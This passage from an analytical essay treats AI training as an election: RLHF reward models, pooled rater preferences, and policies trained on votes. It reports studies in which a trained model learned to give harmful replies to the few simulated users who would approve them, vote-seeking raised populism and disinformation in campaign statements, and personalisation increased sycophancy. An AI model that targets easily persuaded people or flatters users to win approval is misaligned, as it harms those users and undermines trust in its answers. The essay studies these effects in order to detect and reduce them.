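| Qwen, with voters' comments | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 23.0% → 24.5% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, with voters' comments | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

In one case, a statement that had called the candidate a defender of the Constitution became an attack on "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou's headline figures come from two different models. Llama gained 4.9 points in votes, while Qwen produced 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The same Llama model produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. Disinformation was rare to begin with, so its percentage increases amount to about 13 to 16 more statements out of 1,024.

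The rise in populism is a more reliable result than the rise in disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by traits such as age, education and income, populism rose by between 14% and 25%. Disinformation fell by 12% in one of the four cases and rose by at most 8% in the others, averaging no change. El and Zou didn't include a model trained on randomly chosen statements, which would have been a useful comparison because further training can change a model's style regardless of the votes. They also didn't test the campaign statements on real voters. In a separate sales experiment, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56% of the time.

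Every voter saw the same statements and received nothing from them, so the experiment shows that seeking votes can change what a model says, but not that it can change who receives benefits. A model could promise benefits to a particular group, but El and Zou measured only populism and disinformation in the statements.

### Raters as an electorate

Developers hold something like an election when they ask many people which of two chatbot answers is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use people's choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

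The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers X and Y have scores r_X and r_Y, a rater chooses X with probability

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_X − r_Y))).

The same curve described uncertain votes in the five-person fund. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, but it finds one set of scores for everybody, even though raters disagree.

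Suppose 70% of raters prefer X by 1 unit of utility and 30% prefer Y by 3 units. Y is better on average, by 0.2 units. A rater in the majority chooses X 73.1% of the time and a rater in the minority chooses it 4.7% of the time, so X wins

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6%

of all comparisons. The reward model therefore scores X higher than Y, by about 0.10. The minority's stronger feelings do count for something, since X would win 70% of comparisons if everyone always chose their favourite. If choices followed utility only half as closely, X would win 49.0% and the reward model would correctly favour Y, because noisy votes partly register intensity.

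Training the chatbot can turn this narrow lead into a strong preference for X. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original gives X and Y equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the trained chatbot gives X 89% of the time.

Raters close to indifference also have extra influence, as swing voters do. Suppose a small change to X adds the same utility for any rater it suits. The change would win X more than four times as many additional comparisons from a majority rater as from a minority rater, because the majority rater is only 1 unit from indifference and the minority rater is 3 units away. This advantage is separate from the majority's greater numbers. No rater gains influence by being pivotal, because the reward model learns from every comparison, not from the overall winner.

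*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. For poorer students, this information may decide whether they can afford to go. If developers pool everyone's preferences, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although mentioning it would do more good on average.

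The reward model doesn't always give the majority's favourite answer the highest score, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters like answer A best, then B, then C, while 40% like B best, then C, then A, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. A beats B by 60% to 40%, but the reward model scores B highest, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C). B is also the best answer for welfare if each step in a rater's ranking is worth one unit of utility.

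Raters can exploit this rule. If A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, much like people who expect to live under a redistribution policy that learns from their votes.

The scores can still rank answers by average utility under some conditions, such as when individual raters' departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because answers about the grant divide people far more than other answers do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters always choose the answer they prefer, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

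They found a related problem in a real, public collection of comparisons, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts that people had designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on judgements about harm. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, so the result confirms that pooling judgements can hide a conflict but doesn't show a majority of people overruling a minority.

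### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated the worst-case loss as a ratio they call distortion. They measure each person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number, β, to describe how closely people's choices follow their utility. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

Suppose 9.2% of users value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all other answers at 0.04. At β = 5, the special answer wins half of its comparisons with any other answer, because the few who value it almost always choose it and everyone else only slightly prefers the other answer. The other answers also win half of their comparisons with each other. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.092, while each of the others has about 0.036. If each rater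 makes only one comparison, the data can't show which answer is best.

No method can therefore guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at β = 5 from one comparison per person when there are many possible answers. RLHF guarantees only that distortion is at most about 6.4 at the same β, if training doesn't limit how far the chatbot can move from the original model.

The loss can be much larger when the chatbot must stay close to the original model, and the chatbot can favour a tiny minority over almost everyone else. For example, raters might almost always compare the chatbot's answers with an expert's, which the chatbot can rarely match.

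| Group | Value of answer A | Value of answer B | Value of the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At β = 5, answer A beats the expert's answer in 3.2% of comparisons and answer B beats it in 3.6%, because the small group strongly prefers B. The reward model therefore scores B above A, even though A is worth more than six times as much on average and would win 71% of direct comparisons with B. The chatbot can't learn to give the expert's answer, so it learns to give B. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. The failure here results from which answers were compared, and a majority vote between A and B would have avoided it.

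These are worst cases built to show what the data can't rule out, and they don't measure how much today's chatbots lose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the Borda ranking instead of average utility. The paper proposes recording how long people take to choose, as evidence of how strongly they feel.

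The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out that the top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than one below it. A high rank is also a poor guide to how a model would divide things between others. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to a group of weaker models, and scored each of the 20 on equality multiplied by efficiency. GPT-5-High, second on Chatbot Arena, came last. The score is a rough measure at best, since random assignment would have beaten 15 of the 20 models.

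### Telling raters apart

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can favour a large or easily persuaded group, but it can't single anyone out. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that could tell people apart would do better, because it could mention the grant to the students who need it. But it could also treat people differently according to how easily it can win their approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) provides the closest evidence of a trained language model doing this. The researchers trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users in therapy-like conversations. Most users gave sensible feedback, but some would approve of harmful replies. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from what they had said earlier and gave them harmful replies, while behaving normally with almost everyone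 else.

The model singled out these users because their approval was easy to win, as the argument's second and third premises predict. But they were neither a majority nor pivotal, and the model harmed them instead of benefiting them, without taking anything from other users. Welfare fell because people approved of replies that were bad for them, which could happen even if a system had nothing to divide among users.

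Chatbots can use a stored profile, as well as the conversation, to work out who they are talking to. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models on questions where agreeing with the user would be inappropriate. Adding a profile that matched the user made every model agree more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that basic demographic details were enough to make a large Qwen model more open to a user's opinions in a debate.

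Not every model shows the effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles didn't make Llama 4 Scout more agreeable, perhaps because it was bad at building them, and information about the user didn't make GPT 5.1 more agreeable either. The three studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on approval caused the behaviour.

Researchers are also building reward models that predict individual people's preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their earlier choices, in order to serve people with different tastes. But a model that predicts how likely someone is to prefer one answer also predicts how close they are to changing their mind, and a system seeking approval could use that to decide which people to try to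 win over.

None of these studies of users' approval gave a model a limited benefit to divide between people. Computing time could be such a benefit, since many models give better answers when they reason for longer. Suppose two users would benefit equally from a few extra seconds of reasoning. One approves of 95% of the answers they get and the other approves of half. If approval follows the logistic curve, a small improvement raises the second user's approval rate about five times as much as the first's. A system trained on approval that could tell the two users apart would therefore give the second more time, much as Lindbeck and Weibull's parties spend more on evenly divided groups.

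## Ways to reduce and detect targeting

To discourage an assistant from favouring the users whose approval is easiest to win, a developer can reward it for something other than approval, which would make the argument's first premise false. Other remedies address the second, third or fourth premise by changing the ballot, the information the policy receives or how votes decide the outcome.

### Rewarding welfare instead of votes

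The most direct alternative is to train on welfare itself. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) did this in *The AI Economist*, training a planner to set income tax rates in a simulated economy where other learning agents gather materials, trade and build houses. They tried two definitions of welfare. One averages the agents' utilities but weights each agent by the inverse of its income, so an agent that earns 10 counts ten times as much as one that earns 100. The other multiplies equality by productivity. In a world with four agents, the trained planner beat a standard formula from tax theory by 8% on the first measure and 12% on the second.

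Zheng and colleagues could calculate utility exactly because they had written the agents' utility functions, but nobody can calculate it exactly for real people. Voters also seem unlikely to accept the planner's policies. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the planner taxed every income level at more than 50%, with rates of up to 80% on lower incomes.

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested a welfare-trained policy on real people. A planner divided a pool of up to 200 units among four players, who each kept some of their share and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40% and refilled the pool. The planner was trained to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. People playing under it kept about 150% more than under the best of three simple rules, which divided the pool in proportion to what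 each player had just returned. Inequality was also lower, although the planner's reward didn't include it. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 at complete equality, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under the simple rule.

The researchers studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. This rule pays players in proportion to what they returned until the pool is almost full, then pays them nearly equally. A retrained planner earned players more than the simple rule, but players said they would rather play again under the simple rule. People can therefore prefer a policy that earns them less to one trained for welfare. However, players received a full explanation of the simple rule and were told only the planner's goal, so their preference may reflect the explanation rather than the rule.

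A designer can also keep the vote-based reward and add a welfare term to it. In the five-person fund, policy B wins 60% of the votes against A and has a total welfare of 12, while A wins half the votes against itself and has a total welfare of 15. A earns the higher reward if each unit of welfare is worth more than 3.3 percentage points of vote share. With a victory reward, B's win counts as 1 and A's tie with itself counts as ½, so the welfare term needs five times as much weight. The weight needed depends on how much the policies differ in welfare, and a designer who already knew that could choose A directly.

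The designer must also decide which measure of welfare to use. The table shows three possible sets of utilities for five people.

| Utilities | Sum | Product (Nash welfare) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 243 | **3** |
| 10, 10, 2, 2, 2 | 26 | **800** | 2 |
| 26, 1, 1, 1, 1 | **30** | 26 | 1 |

The measures pick different winners and need different information. The sum requires comparing one person's gain with another's. The product doesn't, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does require a zero point for each person. Using the lowest utility requires knowing who is worst off. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula in which a single number sets the extra weight on low utilities. As that weight increases, the formula moves from the average, through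 the logarithm (which gives the same ranking as the product), towards the lowest utility. They prove that maximising the average can leave a group below a minimum that the same budget could have met.

Koster and colleagues turned to votes to avoid such choices, but researchers would have to make them again if they added a welfare term. People could instead vote on the welfare measure, ideally before they know whether they will be rich or poor under it. Somebody would still have to measure utility, and anyone whose needs the measure missed would lose out however they voted.

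### Ballots that register how much people care

The second premise is that a unit of benefit wins more votes from some people than from others. If people scored each policy honestly on a common utility scale, and the system's reward were the total score, each unit of utility would earn the same reward whoever received it. In the five-person fund, A would score 15 and B would score 12.

Score ballots are vulnerable to exaggeration. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5. If one of the three people who gain from B gives B a 5 and A a 0, instead of an honest 4 and 3, B wins by 13 to 12. If all five people exaggerate, B wins by 15 to 10, the same 3–2 split as in an ordinary vote. Score ballots therefore lose an advantage of ordinary votes between two policies, in which nobody gains by voting against their own preference.

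Using scores to protect the worst-off person makes exaggeration even more powerful. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, note that under such a rule a voter can give their favourite policy the top score and every other policy a zero. A single zero lowers a policy's worst score to the minimum, so every voter has something close to a veto.

Li and colleagues try to design a voting rule that resists exaggeration. They train one neural network to fill in each voter's ballot in whatever way serves that voter best, and another to choose a winner with high welfare from those ballots. Training requires the voters' true utilities, which in practice means treating some existing set of ratings as honest.

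Quadratic voting, proposed by the economist Glen Weyl, discourages exaggeration. People buy votes with credits, and casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. The cost of each additional vote is roughly proportional to v, so people who spend sensibly buy votes in proportion to their stakes. B's three winners, who gain 1 unit each, might buy one vote apiece. The two losers, who lose 3 units each, would then buy three apiece, and A would win by 6 to 3.

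This works only if the credits have another use. If everyone receives 9 credits for a single ballot, they will all spend them on three votes each, and B wins by 9 to 6. Researchers would need to run a series of ballots or let people keep unspent credits as money. With money, buying votes is a smaller sacrifice for rich people than for poor people. People can also cheat by splitting their purchases across accounts, since three votes cost 9 credits from one account but only 3 credits in total from three accounts.

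Developers of language models can at least keep the information about intensity that they already have. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many of them replace raters' split judgements with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win, so a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one.

Some people may seem hard to win over only because the voter model predicts their preferences badly. Ding and colleagues offer a method for choosing whose real preferences to collect when AI models predict the rest. It looks for predictions that are probably wrong, and can prioritise the people with the worst predictions or a chosen group. Training with real labels for 20% of comparisons achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using real labels for all of them. These training experiments used synthetic personas and policies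 that didn't divide money, but the same method could show whether a simulated minority is really as unresponsive as it looks.

### Hiding who people are

Designers can attack the third premise by removing names and seat numbers from a policy's inputs, but other inputs can act as proxies. In the investment game, for example, anyone who contributes more than 2 coins can't be a tail player with an endowment of 2.

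The earlier example with a budget of 24 shows how far a policy can target swing voters through a proxy. The swing group's votes responded five times as strongly to utility as the loyal group's, and a policy with access to group membership paid the swing group 20 and the loyal group 4. Suppose the policy has access only to income, and 80% of swing voters but only 20% of loyal voters have low incomes. Average responsiveness is then 0.21 among low-income people and 0.09 among high-income people, so the policy pays the low-income group 16.8 and the high-income group 7.2. Swing voters receive 14.9 on average and loyal voters 9.1. If everyone benefits equally from money, the welfare loss falls from 25% of the budget to about 8%.

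Hiding income as well would remove the remaining gap, but the policy could then no longer give more to people because they were poor. Designers face the same choice with any input that reveals both need and persuadability. They could instead restrict the policy to shared goods, which would prevent it from targeting individuals, but also from helping someone with unusual needs.

Hiding people's histories may reduce performance less. The planner in the common-pool game had a memory, and it learned to exclude people for a few rounds if they returned too little, then bring them back with a generous offer. But Koster and colleagues derived a simple rule from it that used only the size of the pool and the previous round's returns. In their second experiment, they found no difference in players' earnings between the planner and the rule. In the third, the retrained planner did slightly better.

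*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* takes the opposite approach and protects groups by showing the policy who belongs to them. Developers name the groups in advance, and the groups may overlap. Training then looks for a policy that no group would, on average, much prefer to replace with a fixed way of choosing answers. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group could have been 8% better off under its own best fixed choice. Under a method that ignored groups, the equivalent figure was 28%. The method needs to know people's groups during both training and use. It also needs many comparisons from each group, so a group with 1% of users requires about ten times as much data in total as one with 10%. It offers no separate guarantee to groups that the developers didn't name.

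### Changing how votes decide the outcome

Designers can also let training find the allocation that wins the most votes, but limit which allocations can win. In the five-person fund, requiring four people to agree before anything replaces A would protect A completely, because 12 units aren't enough to win a fourth vote. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, a shared good must be worth twice its cost to be safe from transfers under majority rule, but only 1.5 times its cost if transfers need two-thirds of the votes.

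However, a supermajority rule protects the existing policy. If that policy paid two people 6 each and the others nothing, three people would vote for A, but the two favoured people could block it. Someone bribing voters to prevent a change would also need to bribe fewer of them.

A higher threshold changes which voters are pivotal, but a policy can still target them. In the earlier group of three, a victory reward gave the undecided person ten times the influence of either the supporter or the person leaning towards the rival. If the policy needs all three votes, the person leaning towards the rival has about twice the influence of the undecided person and 20 times that of the supporter.

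Guaranteeing everyone a minimum payment works only if the minimum is high enough. With a guarantee of 1 unit each, a policy can still beat A by paying three people 3.33 each, with the same total of 12 as B. The guarantee must be at least 1.5 to stop cash from winning three votes. In a game where people choose how much to contribute, an unconditional guarantee also weakens the incentive to contribute. Limiting the guarantee to people who contribute a reasonable share of their endowment would help, but the designer would have to decide what share is reasonable.

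Another approach gives every voter control of an equal part of the budget. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (Adams, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2025) describes a version called the method of equal shares, which the Swiss city of Aarau used when residents voted on local projects. In the five-person fund, each person would control 2.4 of the 12 units. B's three winners could then claim only 2.4 each, and would do better to join the others in paying for A. But the method can block good projects. If a project cost 12 and was worth 5 to each of four people and nothing to the fifth, the four would have only 9.6 to spend on it. Adams and colleagues note that equal shares often leaves much of the budget unspent. Cities can spend the rest on the most popular projects, but that part of the budget is then decided by majority rule.

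### Influence in proportion to numbers

When one group of raters slightly outnumbers another, ordinary training can produce a chatbot that always gives the larger group's favourite answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which the chance of giving each answer roughly matches the share of people who rank it first. The first requirement is that this chance, divided by that share, never falls below a stated level. The second limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences.

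Developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, which aren't enough to work out exactly how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B first. Every pair also splits evenly if half the raters rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then half the raters rank B first. No method can distinguish these two populations using comparisons alone, so none can guarantee exact proportionality.

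If only 30% of people prefer an answer to some alternative, no more than 30% can rank it first, so comparisons set an upper limit on each answer's share of first choices. Kim and colleagues find this limit for every answer and choose answers in proportion to the limits. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked the answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. The limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C, so the method gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. A majority vote would always choose A, and a standard reward model would score B highest.

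The method also removes the incentive to lie in that example. With a standard reward model, A's supporters gain by falsely saying that they prefer C to B. With this method, the same lie would raise C's limit to 40% and reduce A's share from 60% to 43%. In general, Kim and colleagues prove that lying can't raise the share of a group's favourite above the halfway point between the group's share of the population and 100%. For example, a group with 20% of the population can't get its favourite more than 60% of the time.

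Proportionality makes the chosen answers less popular overall. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard training. But the proportional method chose each group's favourite at least 49% as often as the group's size would justify, whereas standard training never chose some groups' favourites.

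A proportional chatbot doesn't maximise welfare either. In the five-person fund, choosing between A and B in proportion to their supporters would produce an average total of 13.2, which is more than B's 12 but less than A's 15. The chatbot will also sometimes give a harmful answer if a few people want it.

Proportional influence also solves only part of the problem. If each vote adds equally to a policy's chance of running, as in the vote-trained investment game, a victory reward becomes a vote-share reward. This removes the incentive to favour pivotal voters, because nobody is pivotal, but the policy still gains by favouring people whose votes are easy to win.

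### Testing a trained policy

Researchers can check whether a policy favours swing voters by swapping two people's loyalty labels while keeping their endowments, contributions and needs the same. If the payments switch too, the policy is using loyalty. Koster and colleagues ran a similar check in the common-pool game by giving their planner false information about the size of the pool. The planner punished people more when the pool appeared low and made more generous offers when it appeared full.

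This test can miss targeting through a proxy. The policy that saw only income had no loyalty label to swap, yet it paid swing voters more than loyal ones. To detect this, researchers would have to change the simulated voters and retrain the policy. If high earners became the swing voters, the payments of 16.8 and 7.2 should switch.

A second test compares payments with each person's chance of being pivotal. Researchers can estimate this chance by simulating the vote many times and counting how often everyone else splits evenly. They should also measure how strongly each person's vote responds to benefits, since a vote-share reward favours responsive people whether or not they are pivotal. Both measurements should come from a trial in which the two policies make identical offers. A generous payment can make someone's vote almost certain, so a person the policy has targeted may look unresponsive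 afterwards.

Neither test shows whether targeting lowers welfare. To find out, researchers need to train three versions of the policy, one rewarded for vote share, one for victory and one for welfare, in the same environment, with the same simulated people, network and amount of training. They can then compare the total utility and the lowest utility under each. The welfare version shows what was achievable, which the argument's fifth premise requires. Repeating each training run from several starting points would show whether a difference comes from the reward or from chance. The final comparison should use real people.

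### A game with known loyalties

No published experiment appears to have combined these tests with a winner-take-all vote, but the five-person fund could be adapted to do so. Each round, a policy has 12 coins to spend. Every coin it puts into a shared project pays 0.25 coins to each player, so putting in all 12 gives everyone 3. It can also pay coins directly to individuals. After trying two policies, the players vote, and the policy that wins a majority runs ten more paid rounds.

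Researchers can use bonuses to make some players loyal to a policy. Two randomly chosen players receive 15 extra coins per round if the first policy wins, two others receive the same if the second wins, and the fifth gets no bonus. No policy can give anyone more than 12 coins, so the four loyal players have no selfish reason to switch. The bonuses add up to 30 coins whichever policy wins, so researchers can leave them out when comparing welfare.

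The harm from targeting depends on the rival a policy competes against. Against a rival that always funds the project, a policy could win the fifth player's vote by spending 11.9 coins on the project and giving that player the other 0.1, at almost no loss to anyone. If two copies of the policy compete and players vote selfishly, each has to outbid the other until both offer the fifth player all 12 coins. The total then falls from 15 to 12, and the other four players get nothing. Training should therefore use self-play.

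A second version of the game could distinguish pivotal voters from swing voters. With smaller bonuses, three players might each have a 90% chance of voting for the first policy when the offers are identical, and the other two a 10% chance. All five respond equally to an extra coin, but each of the three is pivotal 69% of the time and each of the two only 22%. Under a vote-share reward, a coin spent on the project wins 25% more expected votes than a coin paid to any one player. Under a victory reward, a coin paid to one of the three raises the chance of winning about 10% more than a coin spent on the project. So the vote-share version should keep the project, while the victory version should start to replace it with payments to the three.

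The argument would gain strong support if the vote-trained policies favoured the fifth player in the first game, the payments moved when researchers moved the bonuses, and real players elected these policies over a welfare-trained one that gave them more in total. If the victory version alone abandoned the project in the second game, that would be evidence that it targets pivotal voters in particular.

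Several results would count against it. The vote-trained policies might fund the project as often as the welfare-trained one. They might favour the fifth player by so little that the total hardly changed, which would support the second and third premises but not the fifth. They might also lose real votes after winning simulated ones. This is quite possible because participants in the investment game also considered fairness when they voted, and a loyal player might give up a bonus to reject a policy that pays one person everything.

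Because each group produces only one election result, the experiment would need about 194 groups, or 970 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting that a policy wins 60% of elections rather than 50%. Koster and colleagues recruited 2,508 people for their main test of the vote-trained policy.
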